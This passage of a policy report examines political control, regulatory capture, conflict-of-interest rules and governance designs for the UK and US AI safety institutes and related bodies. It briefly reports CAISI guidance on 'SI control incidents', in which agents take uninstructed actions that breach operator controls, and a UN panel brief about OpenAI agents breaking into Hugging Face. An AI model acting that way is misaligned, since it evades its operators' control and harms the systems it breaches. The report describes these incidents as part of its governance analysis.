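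The case for political control starts from elections. Voters choose a government, which sets priorities and answers for the results, but they do not choose an institute's technical staff. If former lab employees or members of a movement steer the institute's agenda towards their own concerns, a minister is one of the few people who can overrule them.

Critics of the AI safety movement had complained that it neglected harms people already suffer. Kyle removed one such harm, bias, from the institute's remit, but he added others, including fraud and the sexual abuse of children. An institute run by people worried mainly about catastrophe might have left those to the police. Voters who disagree with his choice can see that he made it.

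According to the Associated Press, some people argue that a closer connection to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The center has $10 million and no permanent director, so it could use both. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence that the companies don't want a weak tester.

Critics reply that people can hold a government to account only for what they can see. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. In that case, political control would be how companies captured the center rather than a protection against capture.

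Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects to treating safety as a national security matter because he thinks this favours secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which partly addresses his objection because consumer protection is that agency's job. Toh also complains that decisions of great public consequence are being made without a public explanation, and the chairman's membership does not address this.

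The two sides might agree on conditions for legitimate control. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows three requirements for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe what someone does, a competent body must be able to demand reasons, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost uses them to rate arrangements for governing AI, including UK AISI, but they also apply to how a minister treats an institute.

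Kyle's letter meets the first two requirements fairly well. He gave his decision and his reasons in writing to a parliamentary committee that could question him but could not reverse the decision. The halt at CAISI does badly on both. A senator had to rely on press reports, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### Applying the test of capture

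Capture requires a repeated diversion from the public interest towards one group, and something that the group did must have brought it about.

| Episode | Whom it may have favoured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| British renaming, 2025 | No single group | An open change of policy |
| American renaming, 2025 | American AI companies | An open change of policy, with no evidence here that companies caused it |
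| Burns's removal | The White House, in its dispute with Anthropic | One decision, with no known effect on findings |
| Fall's resignation | Nobody known | No evidence of capture |
| Halt to publication | The administration and American labs | The strongest candidate, but unproven |
| Reporting to the White House | The White House | Too recent to judge |

The American renaming shows a problem with measuring an institute against its official mandate: the government can rewrite the mandate before it diverts the institute. CAISI now has official instructions to help American AI spread, so it is following its mandate when it does so. A critic has to argue that the new mandate is itself against the public interest, and voters disagree about that. If every such change counted as capture, the word would mean little more than a policy the speaker dislikes.

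If the Post's account is right, Burns's removal amounted to a political test for staff. This is only one removal, but a pattern of such decisions could redirect CAISI's work even if nobody altered a report, because ambitious employees would learn which past employers and opinions to avoid.

CAISI published evaluations until the spring, and it probably would have continued without the halt, which the government reportedly ordered. Outsiders cannot tell whom the order benefited without knowing what the unpublished reports contain. Suppose CAISI has withheld ten reports. If eight of them describe hacking abilities in detail, security is a convincing explanation for the halt. If eight describe failed safeguards at American companies, and CAISI could have safely published a short summary, the halt protected those companies and a government that is promoting their products. Members of Congress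 with security clearance could settle the question by reading the reports in private.

UK AISI went 17 days without new American models, but this was a different kind of case, because a foreign government caused the interruption and no British minister had asked for it.

### Effects on the staff

The Associated Press reports that CAISI has lost staff but does not say how many or why. The two former officials who described the reporting arrangement asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still working there. They evidently thought retaliation was possible, but their request does not show that anyone had suffered it.

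The search for a director had lasted more than three months by November. Burns's experience may have discouraged candidates from labs, who have some of the most relevant technical skills. The administration's indecision about what CAISI is for could equally explain the delay. No institute has published figures on applications or refused offers that would help distinguish these explanations.

The British renaming did not visibly hurt recruitment. UK AISI's technical staff kept growing afterwards, though probably more because of its larger budget and rising interest in AI than because of its name.

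The clearest documented effect on professional habits is in the language CAISI uses. The October guidance calls AI agents "SI agents" and defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's controls. Researchers elsewhere usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, so a foreign colleague could easily misread the guidance. The subject of the guidance, however, is reassuring for anyone who feared that the new mission would exclude loss of control. CAISI's official list of example risks does not mention loss of control, but by October 2026 the center was writing about it with two security agencies.

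## Conflict-of-interest rules

Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Under the ordinary American ethics rules, he could have kept the post but would normally have had to stay out of decisions involving Anthropic for a year.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover interests that a person can declare on a form, such as shares, second jobs and job offers. They do not cover cultural capture, which can arise from attitudes that a person cannot declare this way, such as admiration for the engineers they used to work with.

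### Declaration

Recruits start by filling in a form to declare their interests. British ministers' appointees to public boards, for example, must declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that may conflict or appear to conflict with their duties. A declaration prevents little by itself, but it helps officials decide whether to require stronger measures. If they publish it, outsiders can judge that decision.

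An adviser's declaration of interests can be published after the work it bears on has ended. Matt Clifford joined UK AISI's advisory board in November 2023 and led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in summer 2024. Someone requested his declaration under freedom of information law that September, after the review had ended. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) shows that the department published the declaration on 10 October, the same day it answered the request. The department treated the value of individual shareholdings as exempt personal data, so the public could not tell a £500 stake from a £5 million one. It also held no count of the conflicts that officials had found.

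The published forms still show financial ties between two board members, which nobody seems to have been looking for. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, is a general partner at the investment firm Plural and chairs the company Phasecraft. Clifford, who was his vice-chair, owned shares in Phasecraft and had money in the fund Plural Platform, apparently run by Hogarth's firm. This broke no rule. The forms are for declaring conflicts between a person's interests and their public duty, but two board members with shared investments may also find it harder to challenge each other.

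### Hogarth's sale of his shares

When Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he owned part of Anthropic, whose models his team would test. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records his agreement with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, that he "would not hold investments related directly to the work" of the taskforce or the institute. Officials found four such investments: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.

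Hogarth sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that officials had considered out of scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from them.

The sale price was the value in June 2023, whenever the sale took place. If a stake was worth £100,000 when he became chair and £400,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000, and the other £300,000 would presumably benefit the buyer. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value after his appointment, even if favourable comments from the institute had caused it. Taken literally, the formula would also have spared him a loss if the shares had fallen.

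Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on non-public information from the role. He could keep working at Plural as long as he took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also had to give up any direct economic interest in those companies, though he could remain a passive minority investor through a fund.

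Much depends on what counts as "in scope". Hogarth had other investments that officials judged irrelevant, and the published declaration does not name them all, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. The scope can also change. The institute began working on fraud and other crime in 2025, so a company that was irrelevant in 2023 could now be relevant. The declaration dates from February 2025 and lists 9 December 2025 as the end of his term. Hogarth is still chair, but the declaration does not show whether the same conditions apply to his current term.

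### Clifford's frozen holdings

Clifford agreed to different terms when he became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 direct shareholdings, plus others through funds and a partnership. Most of the conditions restricted what he could do with his holdings, and Faculty was the only one he had to give up.

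| | Hogarth, as chair of UK AISI | Clifford, as AI Opportunities Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those directly within the institute's scope | Those with significant business in AI, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure |
| Existing shares | Sell, or give up personal gain | Keep unchanged, except Faculty |
| Public procurement | Recusal where he has an interest | Recusal from every decision |
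| His investment firm | Recusal on companies in scope | Recusal from investment decisions |
| After leaving | Nothing published | Ten weeks of limits on his firm's investments |

The main conditions barred Clifford from making "any new investment" and from altering his holdings without written permission. These rules stop an adviser from buying shares in a company the day before the government announces a contract with it. An adviser who already owns shares in the company still has a motive to favour it, because those shares may rise.

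A freeze can be reasonable for someone with dozens of stakes in small private companies, since such shares often have no ready buyer. Clifford had six months to try to sell his stake in Faculty alone, for no more than its value when he signed, and his appointment was due to last only a year. Hogarth's approach was feasible because so few of his investments were in scope. His approach is still the stronger protection, and a person who will oversee tests of a company should not own part of it.

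Clifford's terms as adviser did not govern his seat at UK AISI. They mention the seat only to record that officials did not expect it to conflict with the adviser role. Officials also did not expect a conflict with his post as chair of ARIA, the public research funder. The published declaration lists no separate conditions for the institute's advisory board.

### The limits of recusal

Recusal works best when a decision has a clear beginning and end. For example, one member of a procurement panel can wait outside while the others choose between two suppliers. An adviser's work on AI policy doesn't divide into separate decisions like this. Clifford had to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest, but if that had included every policy that might help AI companies, he would have had little left to do. Officials must have understood the rule to cover only matters that affected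 particular companies.

Research grants can also create conflicts of interest. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, the commentator Peter Kahl (2026) describes a grant of up to £697,756 from UK AISI's Alignment Project to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio leads the funded research and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, which answers the most obvious objection, but did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared and when they had recused themselves. Kahl adds that an adviser can shape a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The institute published its first call on the day it announced the board, so members could have shaped that call only if the institute had consulted them earlier, and nobody has shown that it did.

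Recusing testers can also weaken the test. Suppose four people in a red team of ten came from the same lab. If all four are recused from testing that lab's next model, the remaining six have to attack it without the colleagues who know its weaknesses best. The lab that supplied the most recruits would then be tested by the smallest team. An institute might reasonably let former employees suggest attacks but exclude them from the final judgement of how serious a weakness is.

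### Rules for ordinary staff

Most testers do not negotiate personal terms with a permanent secretary. General rules for public employees apply to them instead.

| Situation | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab | Declare them; the department can order a sale | Stay out of matters that affect them, unless exempt |
| Former employer | The department decides what to restrict | Usually one year of recusal |
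| Talks about a new job | Report relevant offers | Stay out of matters that affect the possible employer |
| Later jobs | Some need permission, for up to two years | Limits on contact with government |

The American rule on shares is a criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18, which forbids federal employees to take a substantial part in matters that would affect their own finances. It allows waivers and exempts small holdings in listed companies. Unvested equity, meaning shares an employee has been promised but has not yet earned, normally lapses when the employee leaves a lab. A recruit who keeps it still has a stake in the lab's success. If the lab grants a departing employee more than $10,000 as a special favour after learning about the government job, the employee's recusal from matters involving the lab lasts two years instead of one.

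Federal employees who have to sell shares can ask for a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds. Without it, someone who joined a lab early could owe more tax on years of growth than they would earn in a year at CAISI.

Section 208 does not automatically cover people who are not federal employees. NIST's university researchers and associates may do work similar to that of its staff, so their own agreements have to contain equivalent rules. The law does cover people on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, even when a nonprofit pays their salary.

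British rules leave more to the employer. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare business interests and shareholdings that they could advance through their position, and to follow instructions about keeping or selling them. It sets no standard period of recusal from matters involving a former employer. UK AISI does not appear to publish its own policy on whether, or how soon, a former Google DeepMind employee may evaluate a DeepMind model.

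Enforcement has changed in both countries. In October 2025, Britain closed its Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which had advised former ministers and top officials on new jobs. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles cases involving former ministers, the Civil Service Commission handles those involving the most senior officials, and departments decide the rest. The Cabinet Office has therefore been responsible for most of UK AISI's staff since July 2026.

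In the United States, the Office of Government Ethics sets the ethics standards, the Commerce Department's ethics lawyers apply them at CAISI, and the Justice Department can prosecute violations. President Trump removed the ethics office's director in February 2025. He had already revoked President Biden's ethics pledge, which required political appointees to recuse themselves for two years from matters involving their former employers. More now depends on each department's own lawyers, who may have to refuse requests from the leaders they work for.

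### Restrictions after leaving

No general American law stops a CAISI tester from joining a lab the day after leaving. Former employees may never represent a new employer to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on themselves. If they didn't work on the matter but it was under their official responsibility in their last year of government service, the ban lasts two years. Both bans still allow them to help the lab internally.

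Senior employees also may not contact their former agency on official business for a year after they leave. For most staff, basic pay determines who counts as senior, and the threshold was about $195,230 in 2025. CAISI's advertised pay for a research scientist went up to $195,200, about $30 below the threshold, so the rule would not cover an ordinary tester.

Clifford's ten-week limit was also narrow. It applied mainly to Entrepreneur First, his investment company, and the permanent secretary could release him from it early. It did not prohibit him from taking a job at a lab, and it would have expired months before he joined Anthropic in September 2026.

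The case of Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister when UK AISI began, shows how officials weigh such a move. The government's *Advice letter* on his role as a senior adviser to Anthropic noted that he had not had access to official information for 14 months. The Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give the company an unfair advantage, though the letter acknowledged that it was hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. It also gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters. A waiting period makes a former Prime Minister's information less valuable, but it reduces the value of his contacts much less.

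### Clifford, Anthropic and ARIA

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. According to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), they assessed the conflict and agreed conditions with him in August. The conditions required him to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and included safeguards against the company profiting from what he learned at ARIA. Anthropic announced the move on 2 September.

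The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) relays a report that ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those commercial talks and could not see them. Nobody accused him of acting improperly.

In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister four things:

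- what safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence,
- what assessment officials had made before letting Clifford keep the post,
- what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and
- whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal and require a change of role.

Clifford decided to resign two days later. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and both accounts may be true. On 7 September a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether officials had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, whether the government would publish the assessment, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies.

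McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He explained who had agreed the conditions and when, but did not reproduce the assessment or give its criteria. He also did not answer her fourth question, which the resignation had made the most interesting. He did ask officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

Clifford was to stay until 6 November, under stricter conditions, while the department looked for a successor. ARIA had to report every two weeks on how it was applying the conditions, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board. ARIA also could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that period. This ban addressed a weakness in the August arrangement. When a chair only leaves the room, the colleagues who stay still know who employs him, whereas the ban meant they had no new partnership with Anthropic to decide on.

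Officials thought recusal was enough before the public knew, but the arrangement lasted less than a week once MPs heard about it. The facts had not changed, so officials had either misjudged the conflict or given too little weight to how it would look, and it is hard to tell which without the assessment.

### The UN's scientific panel

Disclosure has also not settled a dispute over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel draws on the same small field as the safety institutes, though it is not one itself and tests no models. Its 40 members include Bengio, the co-chair, and Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Barral.

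Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University had raised the issue in July 2026 in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They observed that the panel's report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it included no declarations of members' interests. They added that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

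In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) made a sharper accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". A disclosure system is supposed to find conflicts, so this is less damning than it sounds. The important question is whether a member with a conflict helped write the passages it affected.

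Under the rules described in the United Nations' *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. According to Kahl, officials checked these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. If so, the UN probably knows a good deal about the members' interests, but the panel's report does not show which of them recused themselves from what.

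Better conflict-of-interest rules might come with more government control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the resolution establishing the panel did not settle how it would adopt rules of procedure. The UN's climate panel has a plenary of member states that decides its conflict-of-interest policy. But governments also approve that panel's summaries line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider its sharpest independence problem. The AI panel's findings need no UN approval, and it may have this greater freedom partly because governments agreed on so little.

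The panel's first brief, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, offers some evidence about its conduct. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the incident as a problem with the model's aims when the company should be liable for poor security. That framing could suit a lab, but the brief also traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and discusses civil liability. The choice of such an awkward subject for OpenAI also suggests that the panel was not set on protecting the company.

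### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

Restrictions on later jobs are based on the idea that people are lenient toward a company they hope to join. Economists have tested this idea at agencies with far more staff than any AI institute.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Many examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications, so an examiner may judge the work of a future employer. Examiners granted roughly 10 to 20 percent more patents on applications from the firms that later hired them than on applications from other firms.

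Three results together make favouritism a more likely explanation for the gap than firms hiring examiners who already appreciate their work. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and this effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents also received fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It covered their work on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC generally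 appear to have been tougher, though the study found some signs of leniency in Washington.

This result is a correlation, and talent could explain part of it, since gifted lawyers win larger penalties and get better job offers. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every regulator who wants a private job enforces the rules leniently.

The two findings are compatible because the employers wanted different things. A patent examiner can please a law firm by approving its application, and few outsiders will notice one generous decision among thousands. An SEC lawyer's opponent is the accused company, but the future employer is a law firm that needs people who know how to fight such cases, so a lawyer who loses on purpose looks incompetent to potential employers.

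Studies of credit analysts suggest that the prospect of a new job can encourage both accurate work and favoritism toward a future employer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that analysts gave inflated ratings to companies they were about to join but not to the other companies they rated. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that the prospect of a job at an investment bank could make analysts more accurate.

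An AI lab is an unusual employer in this respect because it hires people with the same skills used to test its models. A tester who finds a serious flaw in one lab's model may lose an offer there but look more valuable to its competitors. This doesn't protect a tester who wants to work for one particular lab.

American staff must stay out of matters that affect a company once they begin discussing a job with it. This rule would apply to the last stage of the analysts' behaviour but not to much of the examiners' leniency, which extended to firms that never hired them.

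### The cost of cooling-off periods

A longer ban on joining the companies that an institute tests would further reduce the temptation to favour them, but it would also put off recruits. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012), by Marc Law and Cheryl Long, compared members of the American state commissions that regulate utilities. Commissioners in states that restricted later employment were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The restrictions may not have caused the whole difference, because states with such laws may differ in other ways, such as having had a scandal that prompted the law.

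Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022) that federal employees will give up pay to avoid a one-year ban on contacting their former agency. The ban applies above a salary threshold, and payroll records showed salaries bunched just below it. In the agencies with the strongest links to well-paying industries, about a third of the regulators near the threshold seemed to respond, giving up around 5% of their potential pay.

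That ban only limits contact with an agency. A ban on working for a lab at all would cost an AI tester far more. Suppose a tester at UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 could earn £400,000 at a lab, but must first spend a year in another job at the old salary. The tester would lose £255,000, or £127,500 for each year of a two-year stay at the institute, which is most of the institute's salary. A recruit who was already giving up a lab salary to join might well turn down the job.

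The institute could soften the effect of a waiting period by paying people while they wait. If 20 testers left each year and each received six months' pay at the top rate, this would cost £1.45 million, about 2% of UK AISI's annual budget. But a researcher's knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and many would object to being idle for six months, even at full pay. They could spend the time at a university or a nonprofit, where they could publish and would not be working for a company they had just tested.

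## Staffing and governance designs against dominance by one source

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to individuals, so an institute's staff could obey every one of them while most of its leaders came from a single lab or a single minister controlled its budget. Several governments and researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the institution itself. Most of these designs weaken one source of influence by strengthening another, so the choice of design depends on which source poses the greatest risk to the institute.

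### Dividing the top posts

UK AISI divides its top posts among people from investment, politics, the civil service, a university and a lab. This mix would make it hard for a lab or a university to impose its habits. The government could do so more easily, because it makes the senior appointments and no published rule requires the mix to continue.

The US institute had equally varied leadership in April 2024, but the next administration still rewrote the institute's mission in 2025.

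Legislators can require balance in an agency's leadership. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Even so, President Trump removed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, years before his term ended.

A quota based on career would be harder to write than one based on political party. Jade Leung, for example, has worked for OpenAI and for the Prime Minister and now holds a fellowship at Stanford, so she could fill any seat reserved for labs, government or academia. A cap on people who worked at a lab in the past three years would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude some of the people who know the newest models best.

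Sharing decisions among people from different backgrounds may help more than dividing posts among them. For example, an institute could require two leaders from different backgrounds to approve any change that makes a test report milder. Requiring both to approve the whole report would be riskier, since each would then have a veto, as every board member of the Alan Turing Institute once did.

### Host bodies outside Britain and the US

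Britain and the US placed their institutes inside government departments. Five other countries chose different arrangements in 2024 and early 2025. The table's last two columns are inferences from each structure, since nobody appears to have compared how independent these institutes are in practice.

| Country | Host at the start | Influence it should limit | Influence it may increase |
|---|---|---|---|
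| Singapore | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | Ministers and labs | Academics and their funders |
| France | Four existing public bodies | A new founding group | Research and security agencies |
| South Korea | A public electronics laboratory | Private labs | The laboratory's own engineers |
| Japan | A public IT agency, with several ministries involved | Any single ministry | The civil service as a whole |
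| Canada | The industry department, with two research programmes | Any single research group | The industry department |

Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre, founded in 2022, its AI safety institute. The centre is based at a university, which can hire researchers without civil service procedures and whose staff expect to publish. But the centre began with about $37 million of mostly public money, so ministers still have influence over it. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had come to work like the British institute or had mainly been renamed.

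France formed its institute, INESIA, by linking four existing organisations without creating a new legal body. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. Two parts of government steer it, one responsible for national security and the other for business. Most of the staff already had jobs at the four partners, so a small group of founders could not fill the institute with people like themselves. The weakness is that each partner has its own budget and priorities to protect, much as the founding universities did at the Alan Turing Institute.

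South Korea placed its AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). This gives testers a career that does not depend on private labs, but ETRI also develops AI technology. Its testers could therefore face a mild version of the conflict of interest that labs have when they test their own models.

Japan's institute has a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and officials from several ministries and agencies agree on the institute's direction. The first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and had earlier worked at IBM, so she had no frontier lab to favour. One risk of this design is that a committee of ministries may settle on whatever none of them opposes. Araujo and colleagues described Japan's work on standards as light-touch, which is consistent with that risk, but Japan's general preference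 for voluntary guidance explains it equally well.

Canada budgeted C$50 million for its AI safety institute and split the research between two bodies. CIFAR, a research charity, runs a programme in which academics propose the questions, while the National Research Council works on questions that the government chooses. Neither side can set the whole agenda, but the split could leave the academics without access to sensitive results and the government's scientists without much outside criticism.

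### Advisory boards and the EU's scientific panel

An advisory board is the easiest way to bring in people from other backgrounds, but usually the weakest. UK AISI's first board had members from varied backgrounds, but the government chose them and has not published any power they had to make it respond to their advice. A board like this mainly strengthens whoever appoints it, because famous members make decisions look well supported even if nobody took their advice.

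The European Union has given its experts' independence more formal protection. Article 68 of the EU AI Act creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission selects the members, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest.

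The Commission's rules of March 2025 allow the panel up to 60 members, with renewable two-year terms, and spread the seats among European countries, which stops one large country from dominating. The rules do less to prevent dominance by one profession or school of thought. The Act requires balance by gender and geography but does not mention funders or research communities, so members from different countries could still all have learned their subject from the same few papers.

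The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or meet the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission can then choose whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or order changes. Panel members can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out an evaluation.

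This design restrains labs more than it restrains the Commission, which picks the members and decides whether to renew them and what to do about their alerts. A member who wants another two years has some reason to avoid displeasing the Commission. A single non-renewable term of four years would remove that incentive with little downside, provided enough qualified people applied.

UK AISI has learned a good deal from people who recently left labs, but a strict reading of the EU's independence rule would exclude those who still hold shares from the panel. The AI Office can hire them as staff instead, so the panel may work best as a check on a technical team with closer ties to industry.

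### Fixed terms and rotation

A fixed term protects a director from a minister only if the minister cannot end it early. A fixed term also makes a founder leave when it ends, unless someone renews it. Ian Hogarth has stayed on as chair of UK AISI past the published end of his term, so the term has not limited how long he serves.

Rotation applies the same idea to people in less senior posts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside evaluators could work inside labs, notes that the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. An inspector may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Inspectors see the same managers every day and often live in the same town, and the limit is meant to keep those ties from affecting their judgement. Each rotation also removes someone who knows the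 plant's history.

Because the limit applies everywhere, researchers cannot compare plants that have it with plants that don't. One well-known failure suggests that it does not guard against industry influence on senior staff. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had missed the corrosion for years. But senior NRC staff had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspections, and the agency's inspector general blamed that decision in large part on a wish to spare the owner the expense. Rotating the inspectors at the plant would not have changed it.

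Research on other inspectors gives more direct evidence. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions and found that the results depended partly on the auditor. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally audited before, and better-trained auditors reported more.

Evidence on rotating financial auditors is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) examined China, where the partner in charge of a company's audit must hand over after five years, and found more corrections to accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The new partner sees the accounts afresh, and the departing partner knows that someone will soon check the work. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt,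 Sharma, Simpson and Tanyi, 2014) found that reporting in the United States was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two.

An institute could keep some of the benefit of both by staggering the changes. Suppose six testers cover one lab, and each year the two who have been there longest move to another lab and are replaced. Nobody stays with the first lab for more than three years, and four of the six always have at least a year's experience of it. CAISI could hardly do this with its small staff. For small organisations, Charnock and colleagues suggest instead that staff who do not work with the lab review the findings from time to time.

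Rotation probably matters less for UK AISI's red team, whose tests are short and whose members often leave within a few years anyway. The people who manage relations with a particular lab are more likely to grow too close to it.

### Legal footing

Most of the designs so far depend on a government that wants them to work. A law could bind a government that doesn't. It could contain four protections, each of which restrains someone different:

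- **A statute** that sets out the institute's purpose would force ministers to go to Parliament before abolishing or redirecting it.
- **Guaranteed funding** over several years would stop ministers from punishing a report with a budget cut, and would reduce the appeal of outside donors.
- **Power to require access** would mean that labs could no longer refuse a model to a critical tester.
- **A duty to publish** would restrain ministers and labs, as well as an institute that has grown too cautious.

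Britain has already tried much of this in economic policy. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which checks the government's economic plans, has operated under its own statute since 2011. It has a legal right to the government information it needs and must publish forecasts. The Chancellor of the Exchequer cannot appoint its chair without the consent of a House of Commons committee.

A gap in the protections became obvious in September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without asking for an OBR forecast. The OBR's draft forecast stayed unpublished, and markets reacted badly to the plans. Parliament changed the law in 2024 to let the OBR produce a report on its own initiative when a government announces large measures without one. An AI institute would need the same freedom, because a duty to publish what the minister commissions does not cover tests the minister never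 requests.

No law can guarantee funding forever, since a later parliament can change it. The British government has no statutory obligation to continue the institute's current funding. A duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous details. A sensible version might require the institute to name every model it tested and describe its findings in general terms, and allow a security-cleared committee of Parliament to read the rest.

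#### The EU AI Office and UK AISI

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commission decision and the AI Act | No statute of its own |
| Documents from a lab | Can demand them | Can ask |
| Access to a model | Can require it, including source code | Voluntary agreements |
| An unsafe model | Can order changes or withdrawal from the market | Can report the problem |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

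The European Commission formally holds the enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office acts on its behalf. These powers began to apply in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the office uses them. They should make the office less afraid of offending labs, but it is still not independent of the Commission, which also wants European companies to succeed in AI. The Beim report found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York deferred to banks even though it had strong powers over them.

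A British power to require access would have helped only partly in September 2026. The British government could have used it to make Anthropic explain itself and to threaten the company's sales in Britain, but Anthropic might then have had to disobey either the British or the US government.

#### British proposals

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said legislation would make the labs' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. These changes would have restrained both labs and ministers.

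The government then became much vaguer. UK Parliament's record shows that in July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute's powers. The record also shows that Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar answer that October, adding that the government wanted to be prepared for the changes AI would bring. Neither minister ruled out a law or promised one. The institute still has no such powers, and its move to the Cabinet Office brought it closer to the centre of government, the opposite of what Kyle had proposed.

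### Several evaluators in place of one

If a government will not make its own institute independent, other organisations can test the same models, so that a minister could not suppress findings by silencing the institute alone. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research already test models, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects labs that sign it to use qualified outside evaluators.

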